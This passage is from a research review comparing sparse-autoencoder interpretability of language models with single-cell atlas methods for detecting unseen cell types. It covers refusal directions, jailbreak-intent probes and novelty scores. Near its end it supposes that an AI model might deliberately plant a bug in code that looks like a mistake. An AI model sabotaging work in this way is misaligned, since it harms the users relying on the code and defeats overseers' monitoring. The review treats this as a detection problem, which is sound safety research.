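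On chat data, the web-text SAE explained 75.4% of the variance, modestly less than the chat SAE's 81.2%. But it needed more than 32 latents to reconstruct the refusal direction better than the chat SAE did with one.

The labels differed as well. Of the three latents that contributed most in the chat SAE, two fired at the end of harmful requests and one at the end of harmless requests. In the web-text SAE, one of the top three often fired at the end of the assistant's answers, and another fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The web-text latent closest to the refusal direction fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". It seemed to represent harm as a topic, which is much more common on the web than requests for help with harm.

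Kissane and colleagues also trained SAEs on Qwen's base model, the version before chat training. An SAE trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text. For this task, the text mattered more than the model version, which supports the view that how often a concept appears in the SAE's own training data is important. Training the SAE on text from the relevant domain is therefore an obvious remedy when such text exists.

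The experiment used one small model, one older type of SAE and a single training run for each kind of text, as the team acknowledges. Later results on other models are less stark. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) took SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models, and trained them further on chat text. The original SAE reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, and the retrained one reached 0.98. The square of the cosine similarity is the share of the direction captured, so the original missed about 26% and the retrained version about 4%. The two preserved the model's ability to predict text about equally well. These figures don't show how many latents each SAE needed, so they can't be compared directly with the result for Qwen.

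*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined the refusal direction of a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B, using a dictionary that again had 32,768 latents. Several latents contributed to the direction, including ones for the stock opening of a refusal, apologies, formal official language and hedging. These are all easy to recognise as parts of a refusal, but they seem to represent its wording more than the decision to refuse, so a refusal in unusual words might not activate them.

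### Good reconstruction from little data

If common concepts account for most of the reconstruction, an SAE should reconstruct well long before its full set of latents has stabilised. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) tests this on three language models, including Qwen3-8B, with four types of SAE. It compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million.

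To measure reconstruction, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's output and checked how well the model still predicted the next token. The gap from the reference was modest with 5 million tokens and usually very small with 25 or 50 million.

The latents themselves took much longer to settle. The team paired the latents of each SAE with those of the reference, once by their encoder rows and once by their decoder directions. A latent had the same counterpart if both pairings gave the same partner. It was a strict match if the cosine similarity was also at least 0.7 in both. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

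| Training tokens | Same counterpart, BatchTopK | Strict match, BatchTopK | Strict match, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 47% |

The looser measure can mislead. In one of the team's examples, a latent for medical topics such as cancer had the same counterpart under both pairings, but the counterpart fired on mathematical expressions and code.

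Even the strict figures may be too high. Two of the three example pairs the team prints have the same position in both dictionaries, out of thousands of possible positions. This would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same random values, and SAEs with different starting values would probably have matched less often.

Ghosh and colleagues don't separate rare latents from common ones, so the claim that the unmatched latents are mostly rare is an inference. It is consistent with the dataset sizes, since a concept that appears once in a million tokens would appear about five times in the smallest training set and 500 times in the reference set.

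They also tried varying the training activations by repeatedly picking the one farthest from those already chosen. This might help rare concepts, but they didn't test whether any rare concept gained a latent. In 79% of comparisons the method produced latents that were easier to describe automatically, but reconstruction got worse. The method also favoured long activation vectors. Those in the smallest set for Gemma-2-2B were on average 29% longer than usual, and activations can be long for reasons unrelated to rare behaviour.

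### Different seeds, different latents

More data would not remove the variation caused by an SAE's random starting values, which a number called the seed determines. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. Using the same strict standard as Ghosh and colleagues, they found that two SAEs shared 42% of their latents for Pythia-160M and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary had 131,000 latents.

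Among nine sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Pythia-160M, a typical one had about 35% of its latents unmatched in any of the other eight. The latents that fired most often tended to appear in every SAE, and the rarest tended to appear in only one. There were many exceptions, so frequency is only part of the explanation. The share of latents with matches fell as dictionaries got larger and rose with longer training.

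Some of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test, but a second SAE had no equivalent latent. If a safety team searches one dictionary for a behaviour and finds no latent, the cause could therefore be the random seed used to train that dictionary.

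*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared 96 top-k SAEs for GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. A latent counted as stable if a similar direction appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and as unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. Training on more text reduced the unstable share, but that share levelled off at around 8% with 10 billion tokens.

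The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and mostly responded to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing them barely affected reconstruction, even when the team removed four times as many to allow for their lower frequency. This is reassuring about ordinary text but less so about rare behaviours, because even the unstable latents, at about one token in 550, were mostly far more common than the behaviours a safety team would worry about.

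Together, the unstable latents covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, though their individual directions differed, so they aren't simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect on artificial data by placing 20 of 100 features in a single plane. Each SAE recovered the plane but divided it differently, and a given latent for the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. In such a case the SAE captures the information, but no latent reliably represents one particular feature.

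Several runs are more likely than one to produce such latents. If a latent appears in 25% of runs, ten independent runs have a 94% chance of producing it at least once. If it appears in 5%, the chance is only 40%. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the latents that recurred most often across runs, and after brief further training these explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones. Selecting latents this way makes a dictionary more reproducible, but it discards those that appear in few runs, one of which might be the only latent for a rare concept.

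Reproducibility also depends on the type of SAE. In the same study, ReLU SAEs with the usual sparsity penalty had almost no unstable latents. Top-k SAEs were less reproducible, but at similar sparsity they explained 89% of the variance, compared with 83% for the ReLU SAEs.

### What a larger dictionary adds

Larger dictionaries contain finer versions of old latents, an effect called feature splitting, as well as entirely new latents. Templeton and colleagues found that one San Francisco latent in their smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents, while the smallest had no nearby latents that seemed related.

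In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask trained SAEs of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 to see how much of a larger dictionary is new. For each latent in the larger dictionary, they found the closest match in the smaller one, and they called the latent novel if the cosine similarity was 0.7 or less. They estimated that about 35% of the latents in a larger dictionary are novel and that the remaining 65% repeat or refine something in the smaller one.

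One experiment tested whether the novel latents carried new information by inserting latents from a dictionary of 1,536 into one of 768, one at a time. Of the 657 novel latents, 628 reduced the reconstruction error. Most of the non-novel latents increased it, because the smaller dictionary already had latents for the same information and the reconstruction then included it twice. Adding all 657 novel latents cut the error by almost 10%.

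One of the novel latents fired on the phrase "make sure". The closest latent in the smaller dictionary was for words such as "suggest" and "note", with a cosine similarity of only 0.35. On text where the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 22% higher than on other text, and the larger SAE's was 13% higher. So a missing latent can show up as higher error on individual inputs, although this text was evidently harder for both SAEs.

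Even latents that seem specific in a large dictionary may be combinations of other features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* describes training a second SAE on the directions of the first one's latents. A latent for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The Einstein latent is convenient for someone searching for him, but a smaller dictionary could have expressed much of the same information with latents it already had. The paper concludes that larger dictionaries alone are unlikely to produce one correct and complete list of features, and recommends trying several sizes for each task.

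### What average reconstruction says about rare concepts

A high average score limits how much common text an SAE can reconstruct poorly. Suppose an SAE explains 81% of the variance, as the chat SAE for Qwen did, and every token contributes equally to the total. The missing variance is 19%, so at most 38% of tokens can be missing half or more of theirs. The SAE therefore captures more than half of the variance on at least 62% of tokens.

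Explained variance is an average over tokens, so a high score doesn't guarantee that an SAE captures a rare concept. If a concept appears once in a million tokens, explained variance would have to be at least 99.99995%, far higher than any SAE reaches, to guarantee that the SAE captures even half of the variance on those tokens.

Researchers can learn more by testing the concept directly. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in requests that used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals. A probe using the whole activation was almost perfect, even on kinds of jailbreak absent from its training examples. A probe using only one SAE latent could not fit its training examples. A probe using about 20 latents could, but it did clearly worse than the full probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed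 only about half the gap.

The model's activations therefore contained the information about harmful intent, but no single latent captured it well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to an SAE's usefulness for such tasks. Tests like these need labelled examples of the concept, which may not exist for the rarest behaviours.

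## Mapping new cells onto a fixed atlas

Biologists can test how an atlas handles an unfamiliar cell type by removing an easily recognised type before training, then mapping new cells that include it. In many of these tests, the missing type is placed separately from the other types, even though the atlas has no name for it. Whether this happens depends on the mapping method, the atlas, and how common and distinctive the missing type is.

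### Three ways to place new cells

Suppose a laboratory has an atlas of the pancreas built from three studies and wants to add cells from a fourth. It could train a new atlas on all four studies. Researchers usually treat this as the gold standard, but it takes a lot of computing and changes the position of every cell in the atlas. It also requires the original data from the earlier studies, which privacy rules may prevent the laboratory from getting.

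A much faster option is projection, which leaves the atlas's model unchanged and places new cells using its saved weights. *Efficient and precise single-cell reference atlas mapping with Symphony* (Kang, Nathan and colleagues, 2021) describes one such method. Symphony uses the saved weights to convert a new cell's gene activity into a short list of numbers, then finds the closest clusters of atlas cells. Finally, it estimates how the new study's measurements differ from the atlas's and subtracts the difference. Placing 10,000 cells on an atlas of 500,000 took about a second, compared with 80 minutes to integrate all the cells again.

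Azimuth, a free web tool, also uses projection. Its atlas of human blood, described in *Integrated analysis of multimodal single-cell data* (2021), contains RNA and surface-protein measurements from about 160,000 cells. The method finds the combinations of genes that best reproduce the similarities between cells in the combined data. It then applies the same combinations to new cells, which may have only RNA measurements.

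Between these two options is scArches, which makes a small change to the model for each new study. Lotfollahi, Naghipourfar and colleagues (2021), in *Mapping single-cell data to reference atlases by transfer learning*, set out the steps:

1. Train a conditional autoencoder on the atlas's studies. Its encoder takes a cell's gene activity and a label for the study, and compresses them into a short list of numbers, which is the cell's position. Its decoder rebuilds the gene activity from the position and the study label. Because the decoder receives the study label separately, the position doesn't need to record which study the cell came from.
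2. Freeze all the weights.
3. Add an input for the new study, with new weights that connect it to the first layers of the encoder and decoder. These weights are called the adaptor.
4. Train only the adaptor, on the new cells.
5. Run the new cells through the encoder to get their positions, and label each one according to its nearest neighbours in the atlas.

For a cell from the new study, the encoder's first layer computes

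h = max(0, Gx + a)

Here x is the cell's gene activity, G holds the frozen gene weights, and a is the encoder's half of the adaptor, with one number for each unit in the layer. The adaptor therefore adds the same offset to every cell in the study. If the first layers of the encoder and decoder have 128 units each, a new study needs only 256 new numbers.

To test whether training so few weights is too restrictive, Lotfollahi and colleagues built an atlas from 250,000 mouse brain cells and mapped two further studies onto it. They trained either the adaptors alone, the whole input layers, or every weight. Training the adaptors alone involved four to five orders of magnitude fewer weights than the alternatives, yet it performed competitively on ten measures of how well a method removes batch effects and keeps cell types apart.

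### Removing a cell type on purpose

In its best-known test, the team built an atlas from three studies of the human pancreas, leaving out all the alpha cells, which make the hormone glucagon. It then mapped cells from two more studies, including alpha cells, onto the atlas. Cell types already in the atlas matched their counterparts, while the alpha cells formed a separate cluster. The result was the same when the team also removed gamma cells from the atlas.

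Leftover batch effects could also produce a separate cluster, but they are unlikely to explain this one. The alpha cells from the two new studies mixed well with each other even though the studies used different sequencing methods, and the studies' other cells mixed with the atlas.

A harder test used natural killer (NK) cells, immune cells that closely resemble NKT cells. When the atlas lacked NK cells but included NKT cells, the NK cells formed their own cluster close to the NKT cells. When the atlas lacked both, the two types formed separate clusters near each other. The team also mapped about 90,000 mouse cells from 24 tissues onto an atlas that had no cells from the trachea, and the 9,330 tracheal cells formed a distinct cluster.

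Much of this evidence is two-dimensional plots with cells coloured by labels the researchers already had. Hrovatin, Sikkema and colleagues (2025) warn in *Considerations for building and using integrated single-cell atlases* that judging integration by eye from such plots can be misleading. A user with unlabelled cells would also have a harder task, because they would have to notice the cluster before trying to identify it.

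### Why an unseen type can separate

The frozen weights encode differences in gene activity that the model learned from other cells, and an unseen type can have a new combination of those differences. A single unit in the encoder's first layer is enough to illustrate this. Suppose it computes

h = max(0, x₁ − x₂ + a)

where x₁ and x₂ are the activities of two genes. The atlas has two cell types, with activities of (5, 1) and (1, 5). With a at 0, their readings are 4 and 0, so the unit separates them.

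A new laboratory's method adds 1 to every measurement of the first gene. An adaptor of −1 cancels this, so the known types again give 4 and 0. The laboratory's sample also contains an unseen type with true activities of (4, 2), measured as (5, 2). Its reading is 5 − 2 − 1 = 2, halfway between the known types. The model was never trained on this type, but the comparison it learned between the two genes still gives the type a different reading from either known type.

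The adaptor shifts every cell's input by the same amount, so it can't selectively move unseen cells onto a known type. More generally, Lotfollahi and colleagues assume that different effects, such as a disease and a batch effect, usually point in unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space. If so, a model trained without data on the disease shouldn't remove its effect.

Researchers mapped cells from the lungs of COVID-19 patients and healthy people onto an atlas of healthy lung, blood and bone marrow. Severely ill patients had many inflammatory macrophages, immune cells that develop from monocytes during an infection and are absent from healthy lungs. These cells formed a separate group closer to monocytes than to the lung's resident macrophages, which matches their origin. The position of an unseen cell type can therefore be informative even when the atlas has no label for it.

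### When an unseen type merges with a known one

The same unit can fail in two ways. First, if another unseen type has activities of (5, 1) and differs from the first known type only in a third gene, which the unit does not measure, both types have a reading of 4 and merge. Second, if every cell in the new study belongs to the unseen type with activities of (5, 2), an adaptor of +1 would give them all a reading of 5 − 2 + 1 = 4, the same as a known type. A biological difference could then be treated as a batch effect. Including healthy cells from the same laboratory makes this second failure less likely.

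Atlas builders leave out most genes. According to Hrovatin and colleagues, they usually select 2,000 to 5,000 of the most variable, and current models can't add others later. A gene that is silent in healthy tissue may be left out, even if it is the clearest sign of a disease. *Feature selection methods affect the performance of scRNA-seq data integration and querying* (Zappia, Richter and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 ways of choosing genes on ten datasets. Detecting unseen cell types took more genes than building a good atlas. For one dataset, of fetal liver, scores for detecting unseen types were highest with every gene included.

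Rare cell types can merge with others even when the atlas contains them. Lotfollahi and colleagues reduced delta cells in their pancreas data, and one kind of monocyte in their immune data, to between 0.1% and 1% of all cells. Below about 0.5%, the rare cells could mix with other types. In datasets of this size, 0.5% is about 80 to 100 cells, so the limit may depend more on the number of cells than on their share.

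No test in the study clearly covers a cell type that is both rare and missing from the atlas. The missing tracheal cells, for example, made up about 10% of the new data. The combination is probably harder to handle than either problem alone, and it is the case that most resembles a rare, dangerous behaviour in a language model.

### How large and varied the atlas has to be

A small atlas gives the model few differences to learn. Lotfollahi and colleagues split about 20,500 immune cells between an atlas and a set of new cells in different proportions, and arranged the data so that each study had one cell type the others lacked. With the smallest atlas, several of these types mixed with others. Results improved until the atlas held at least half of the cells, about 10,000, from more than one study. The team advises against using scArches with an atlas built from a single study, because the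 model can't learn from one study how studies differ.

Variety in the atlas seems to help even when the extra cells have little to do with the missing type. Zappia and colleagues compared the full Human Lung Cell Atlas with versions restricted to immune cells or to epithelial cells, which line the airways, and found that unseen types were generally easier to distinguish with the full atlas. They suggest that the model learns more of the possible differences between cells from more varied data.

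The choice of atlas also affects how accurate the labels are. Shen, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Highly accurate reference and method selection*, studied 672 pairs of datasets from different species. Choosing the reference with their scoring method instead of at random raised label accuracy by 25% to 125%, depending on the labelling method.

### Less favourable results

Other teams have found scArches less reliable than its developers did. Kang and colleagues mapped pancreas cells from four people and two mice onto an atlas of 5,887 human cells. The new cells came from a sequencing technology that the atlas lacked. To measure how well each method removed differences between donors, they calculated the effective number of donors among each cell's neighbours, where 1 means no mixing. For the human cells, the averages were:

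| Method | After mapping | After full integration |
|---|---|---|
| Symphony | 2.67 | 2.55 |
| Seurat, the software behind Azimuth | 2.04 | 2.96 |
| scArches | 1.12 | 2.52 |

The scArches model could mix cells from different donors when it was trained on all the data, but hardly at all when most of the model was frozen. It also disturbed the relationships between cells from the same donor more than the other methods did. The atlas was small and had no data from the technology used for the new cells, which probably put scArches at a disadvantage. Its developers say it is unlikely to remove batch effects stronger than those in its training data.

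*Integrated analysis of multimodal single-cell data* compares scArches with Seurat by mapping about 53,000 blood cells from their RNA alone, then using the cells' surface proteins as a partial check on the labels. The two methods labelled 32.9% of the cells differently, and the proteins supported Seurat's label more strongly in 73.8% of those cases. For example, some cells that scArches labelled as regulatory T cells lacked CD25, a protein typical of that type.

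More recent tests found similar trouble with batch effects. In *Continual integration of single-cell multimodal data with MIRACLE*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) added batches of blood cells to a model in sequence. Two versions of scArches failed to mix the batches, although the same underlying models succeeded when trained on all the batches together. The models apparently started from a single batch, which is close to what the developers of scArches warn against. On human lung data, *Integrating and mapping single-cell transcriptomics across the entire gene expression space* (2026) found that both scArches and Symphony removed batch effects poorly.

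Projection has the opposite weakness. Kang and colleagues assume that the atlas contains every cell state in the new data, and they acknowledge that Symphony usually places a missing state on the most similar one in the atlas. When they removed Kupffer cells, the liver's resident macrophages, from a liver atlas, Symphony placed new Kupffer cells with a group of closely related immune cells. Zappia and colleagues found that Symphony could not detect new populations, while two conditional autoencoders using the same genes could separate them.

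Zhou and colleagues saw the problem within a single model. They trained it on blood and then gave it cells from tonsil, bone marrow and spleen. Projection alone could not identify cell types that blood lacked, such as the germinal centre B cells in tonsil. These types formed clusters when the team trained the model further on the new cells and a stored sample of the old ones. When the team fine-tuned it on the new cells alone, it failed to distinguish cell types or remove batch effects.

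These results suggest that methods which mix studies thoroughly are more likely to hide a new cell type, while those that preserve it are more likely to leave technical differences behind. The evidence isn't neutral, because most of these teams were testing their own methods, and Zappia and colleagues share two senior members with the scArches team. Hrovatin and colleagues, who also overlap with that team, say that users should always evaluate a mapping but still lack good tools to do so.

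Both approaches remain in use. Sousa, Smolander and colleagues (2025), in *Coralysis enables sensitive identification of imbalanced cell types and states*, present a new projection method that needs no retraining on the new cells. They also designed it for datasets in which similar cell types are missing or unevenly represented, which they say existing integration methods often handle poorly. Mueller, Cujba and colleagues (2026) work on the atlases themselves in *Building optimized single-cell reference atlases with scAtlasTb*.

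### A separate place and a wrong label

A cell unlike any in the atlas can still receive an existing label, because the simplest labelling methods copy the label of the nearest known cells, however far away they are. *scDiagnostics* (2026) shows this with simulated data in which the atlas contained cell types A and B, and the new data also contained type C. The labelling step labelled the C cells as A or B, although they were distinct enough for a separate check to flag them as a group. Some labelling programs can leave a cell unassigned. *scSuperAnnotator* (2026) tested ten of these on a pancreas reference with the alpha cells removed, and found large differences between the best and the worst.

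The problem also affects work on patients. ArchMap is a free website that lets biologists use scArches with large published atlases without writing code. It trains the adaptor for 100 passes through the new data and then assigns labels. *ArchMap is a web-based platform for reference-based analysis of single-cell datasets* (Lotfollahi, Bright and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the site by mapping lung cells from patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease, onto the Human Lung Cell Atlas.

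About 54% of the cells had a counterpart in the atlas in a similar biological state, and the site marked 9% as "unknown" because their labels were too uncertain. So it gave at least 37% the name of a known cell type even though they had no such counterpart. Many of those names may be correct, since a diseased fibroblast is still a fibroblast, but a doctor couldn't tell from the name alone that the cell was diseased. When the researchers went back to the gene measurements, they found that within one group of fibroblasts, *CTHRC1*, a gene associated with scarring, was more active in the cells with uncertain labels.

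### What carries over to feature dictionaries

The experiments on cells suggest that an SAE could separate an unfamiliar behaviour from familiar ones without a latent for that behaviour. The behaviour would activate known latents in an unusual combination, much as the unseen cell type gave a reading halfway between two known ones. This is an inference, but it fits the jailbreak tests by Smith and colleagues, in which a group of latents did better than any single latent.

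The labels would be less trustworthy than the separation. Describing a new behaviour by the names of its active latents is like giving a new cell the label of the nearest known cell, because the description can only use names already in the dictionary. Someone looking for unfamiliar behaviour should therefore compare the full pattern of latents across many examples before relying on the names. However, a behaviour that appears only once or twice can't form a cluster.

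The advice to train on varied data may not carry over to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Differences learned from one tissue can help an atlas model with another, but an SAE trained on more varied text has to divide its latents among more concepts. In the refusal experiment by Kissane and colleagues, training on chatbot conversations worked better than training on general web text.

Researchers could also give an SAE something like an adaptor by freezing the dictionary and learning one fixed offset for activations from a new format, such as a chat layout. This might remove some of the distortion that the format causes, and would take very little compute. As with cells, however, the offset could hide an unfamiliar behaviour if the model showed that behaviour in every example used to learn the offset.

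The alpha-cell test would be fairly easy to copy. Researchers could choose a concept that a language model clearly represents, train one SAE on text from which they have removed every passage they can find about it, and train a second on the full text for comparison. They could then check whether the first SAE's latents still separate passages about the concept from similar passages, and whether someone could identify the concept from the names of those latents. Repeating the test with fewer and fewer examples of the concept would show how common a missing concept must be for anyone to notice it.

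## Detecting cell types the atlas lacks

A biologist with a new sample doesn't know in advance which of its cell types the atlas lacks. Many annotation programs therefore score how unfamiliar each cell looks and label it "unknown" if the score passes a threshold. This works well for cells that differ greatly from everything in the atlas, but it often misses a new type that closely resembles a known one. When cells of new types are rare, most of the flagged cells can be false alarms.

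### Four kinds of score

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence. An annotation program usually computes a probability for each known cell type and picks the most probable. Lee, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *AnnQ*, list several measures of how uncertain that choice is. They include the highest probability, its lead over the second highest, and the entropy:

H = −(1 / log K) Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

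K is the number of known types and pⱼ is the probability of type j. H is 0 when one type has all the probability and 1 when every type is equally likely. Using H to find cells of an unseen type assumes that their probability will be spread over several known types, a hypothesis that *CeLLTra* (2025) states explicitly.

A second score measures how much the labels differ among the atlas cells nearest to the new cell. It works if new cell types fall between known ones.

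Another method scores a new cell directly by its distance from the nearest prototype, which is the average position of a known type's cells. This assumes that cells of new types land farther from the prototypes than cells of known types do.

The fourth score is an autoencoder's error in reconstructing a cell's gene activity. An autoencoder trained only on atlas cells should reconstruct unfamiliar cells less accurately. Similarly, one might hope that an SAE's reconstruction error would rise on an unfamiliar behaviour.

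A small example shows how each assumption can fail. Suppose we measure two genes. Type A cells centre on (0, 0) and type B cells on (4, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in the first gene and no activity at all in the second. Because the second gene never varies in the atlas, the model places cells by the first gene alone, and the autoencoder always rebuilds the second gene as 0. Four new cells would get these scores:

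| New cell | Highest probability | Nearest neighbours | Distance to nearest prototype | Squared autoencoder error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.5 | Mixed | 2 | 0 |
| (12, 0) | Above 0.999 | All B | 8 | 0 |
| (4, 6) | Above 0.999 | All B | 0 | 36 |
| (5, 0) | Above 0.999 | All B | 1 | 0 |

The classifier is more confident about the cell at (12, 0) than about a typical B cell, because A and B are its only options and this cell is far over on B's side. Only the distance score detects it. The cell at (4, 6) differs in a gene that the model does not use, so only the autoencoder detects it. No method detects the cell at (5, 0), since many ordinary B cells are just as far from their prototype. Real autoencoders are more complicated than this one and might detect the cell at (12, 0) by reconstructing it badly, but this is not guaranteed.

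Since the scores fail in different cases, a program can offer more than one. *Single-cell reference mapping to construct and extend cell-type hierarchies* (2023) describes three rules. One rejects cells whose highest probability is below 0.5. Another rejects cells with a high reconstruction error, using a threshold that wrongly rejects about 0.5% of known cells. The third rejects cells whose distance from their predicted type exceeds the 99th percentile of distances among the training cells. The last two thresholds depend only on known cells, so they roughly control how many known cells the program rejects, but not how many new ones it finds.

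### Hiding a known cell type

Biologists use leave-one-cell-type-out testing to measure how many new cells a score detects. They remove each type in turn from the reference, as in the alpha-cell test, and run the program. *Evaluation of Cell Type Annotation R Packages on Single-cell RNA-seq Data* (2020) did this with simulated data containing five cell types. It measured how many cells of the removed type each program labelled "unknown" and how accurately the program labelled the other types. Both measures are necessary because a program that labelled every cell "unknown" would get a perfect result on the first.

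The result depends heavily on which cell type one removes from the reference. *clustifyr* (2020) reports tests of one program on human blood cells. When the reference had no T cells, the program left 57.5% of the T cells unassigned. When the reference lacked only CD4+ T cells, one of the main groups of T cells, it left 28.2% of those cells unassigned. When the reference lacked only the memory cells within that group, the program labelled them as regulatory T cells, a closely related type. Other programs made the same mistake.

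### The lung atlas test

A test on the Human Lung Cell Atlas shows the same pattern with cell types that were really missing. In *Population-level integration of single-cell datasets enables multi-scale analysis across samples*, De Donno, Hediyeh-Zadeh and colleagues (2023) introduced scPoli, a method related to scArches. It labels each new cell by its nearest prototype and uses the distance to that prototype as the label's uncertainty. They trained scPoli on the core of the atlas, which has 166 samples and 58 cell types, then mapped six healthy lung samples from another study. Those samples contained nine cell identities that the core lacked.

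The team called a cell unknown if its uncertainty was above the 90% quantile. This flagged many of the chondrocytes (cartilage cells), red blood cells and Schwann cells, which wrap around nerves. It did not flag natural killer T cells, gamma-delta T cells or regulatory T cells. The program labelled most of these as CD4 or CD8 T cells, two broad types in the atlas.

The original study's labels may partly explain the second group. De Donno and colleagues suggest that the study may have divided its T cells too finely, in which case some of the "missing" types were barely distinct from known ones. Overall, scPoli labelled 75% of the cells correctly, compared with 69% for the model the atlas's builders had used.

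In a second test, on samples from cancer patients, scPoli flagged 85% of the cancer cells and 98% of the red blood cells, neither of which were in the atlas core. However, in the healthy samples, known cells in transition between two types also had high uncertainty, so high uncertainty doesn't necessarily mean that a cell is new.

The quantile is also a questionable threshold. If it is computed from the query's own cells, it flags a tenth of them even when none are new, and misses some new cells when they make up more than a tenth. De Donno and colleagues recommend plotting the uncertainties and choosing a threshold by eye, because the distribution varies a lot between datasets.

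### Distant and near novelty

These tests suggest that a score detects new cell types that are very different from those in the atlas, such as cartilage cells when the atlas has none, but misses new types that resemble known ones, such as an unfamiliar kind of T cell, which are then labelled as a known type. Because known cells also vary, the threshold has to be high enough to accept most of them. If a new type is closer to a prototype than that threshold, most of its cells will be accepted too.

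In the example with types A and B, suppose a program flags every cell more than 2 units from the nearest prototype, which wrongly flags about 2% of known cells. If a new type varies as much as the known types do, the program flags nearly all of its cells when it is centred on (12, 0), but only about 16% when it is centred on (5, 0). Lowering the threshold to 1 raises that 16% to about 52%, but also raises the share of known cells wrongly flagged to about 32%.

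A missing cell type that resembles one in the atlas may still be visible as a group, as the natural killer cells were in the experiments by Lotfollahi and colleagues. Examining clusters could therefore reveal a type that a threshold on single cells misses, if the sample contains enough of its cells.

By analogy, the hardest behaviours to detect in a language model would be those that closely resemble ordinary ones, such as deliberately planting a bug in code, which resembles introducing one by mistake.

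### Confidence in the wrong label

A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the labels it gives with a probability of 0.7 should be correct. *Uncertainty Quantification for Atlas-Level Cell Type Transfer* (Engelmann, Hetzel and colleagues, 2022) measured calibration on about 580,000 cells from the Human Lung Cell Atlas. It compared the nearest-neighbour classifier that scArches uses, a random forest (a collection of decision trees) and two kinds of neural network designed to estimate their own uncertainty.

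They used the expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's stated probability and its actual accuracy. On randomly held-out cells, the error was 0.038 for nearest neighbours, 0.096 for the random forest and at most 0.008 for the neural networks. On a separate dataset that none of the classifiers had trained on, the nearest-neighbour classifier's error improved to 0.021, even though its accuracy fell from 96.4% to 93.1%. A classifier can therefore be better calibrated while making more mistakes. Good calibration also can't guarantee anything about a cell type the classifier has never seen, because every label it could give such a cell is wrong.

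Engelmann and colleagues then hid B cells, mast cells and ionocytes from the classifiers. Ionocytes are the rare airway cells with high *CFTR* activity that Ponting described. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for perfect detection. The curve plots the share of flagged cells that are new against the share of new cells that are flagged, across all possible thresholds.

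| Classifier and score | B cells | Ionocytes | Mast cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, highest probability | 51% | 12% | 71% |
| Nearest neighbours, entropy | 61% | 24% | 83% |
| Deep kernel learning, entropy | 93% | 94% | 95% |
| Multi-output network, disagreement between its parts | 93% | 82% | 96% |

The choice of classifier made a large difference, especially for ionocytes. Rare types tend to get lower values on this measure, so it is easier to compare classifiers on the same cell type than to compare cell types. The test was also easier than a real one, because the team hid the three types from the classifiers but not from the model that had placed the cells in the atlas. That model could already have learned to separate them. Engelmann and colleagues say the methods still need testing on new data mapped onto the atlas.

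A cell label given with high confidence can also miss disease. *scDiagnostics* tests this with blood cells from 24 healthy people and 100 COVID-19 patients. Severe infection changes the activity of many genes in monocytes, a type of white blood cell, but standard annotation programs still labelled the altered cells as ordinary monocytes, often with high confidence. As with the diseased fibroblasts on ArchMap, the label isn't exactly wrong, but it leaves out the changes caused by disease.

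The *scDiagnostics* software detected many of these cells by comparing them only with healthy monocytes. It uses an isolation forest, which divides the data at random and counts how many divisions it takes to separate each cell from the rest, with unusual cells taking fewer. Comparing cells within a single type can reveal a shift that is small next to the differences between types, so a new cell state close to a known type can sometimes be detected.

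The evidence for this is somewhat weaker than it looks. The developers chose the dataset because they already knew how the disease changes monocytes. They report that activity of *IFI6*, a gene that responds to infection, was about five times the healthy level in the flagged monocytes and 1.4 times in the others. But for this comparison they had flagged cells using 25 infection-response genes, including *IFI6*, so some difference was inevitable. More convincingly, cells flagged using genes from across the genome also tended to have high activity in the infection-response genes.

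The developers also hid three cell types from a mouse brain reference: astrocytes, which are distinctive; microglia, which are rare; and a kind of neuron with a close relative still in the reference. They report high detection scores for all three, even after they shuffled up to 40% of the reference labels or added artificial batch effects.

### Conformal p-values

None of the scores so far has a natural threshold. A distance of 8 means nothing until one knows how far ordinary cells tend to be from their prototypes. Conformal p-values solve this by comparing each new cell's score with the scores of known cells that the model hasn't trained on. López-De-Castro, García-Galindo and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal inference for reliable single cell RNA-seq annotation*, apply the method to autoencoder errors:

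1. Divide the atlas's cells into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Train the autoencoder on the training set.
3. Record the error sᵢ for each of the n cells in the calibration set.
4. For a new cell with error s, count the calibration cells whose error is at least as large, and compute

p = (1 + number of calibration cells with sᵢ ≥ s) / (n + 1)

A small p-value means that few of the known cells used for calibration look at least as strange as the new one. If 9 of 999 do, p = (1 + 9) / 1,000 = 0.01.

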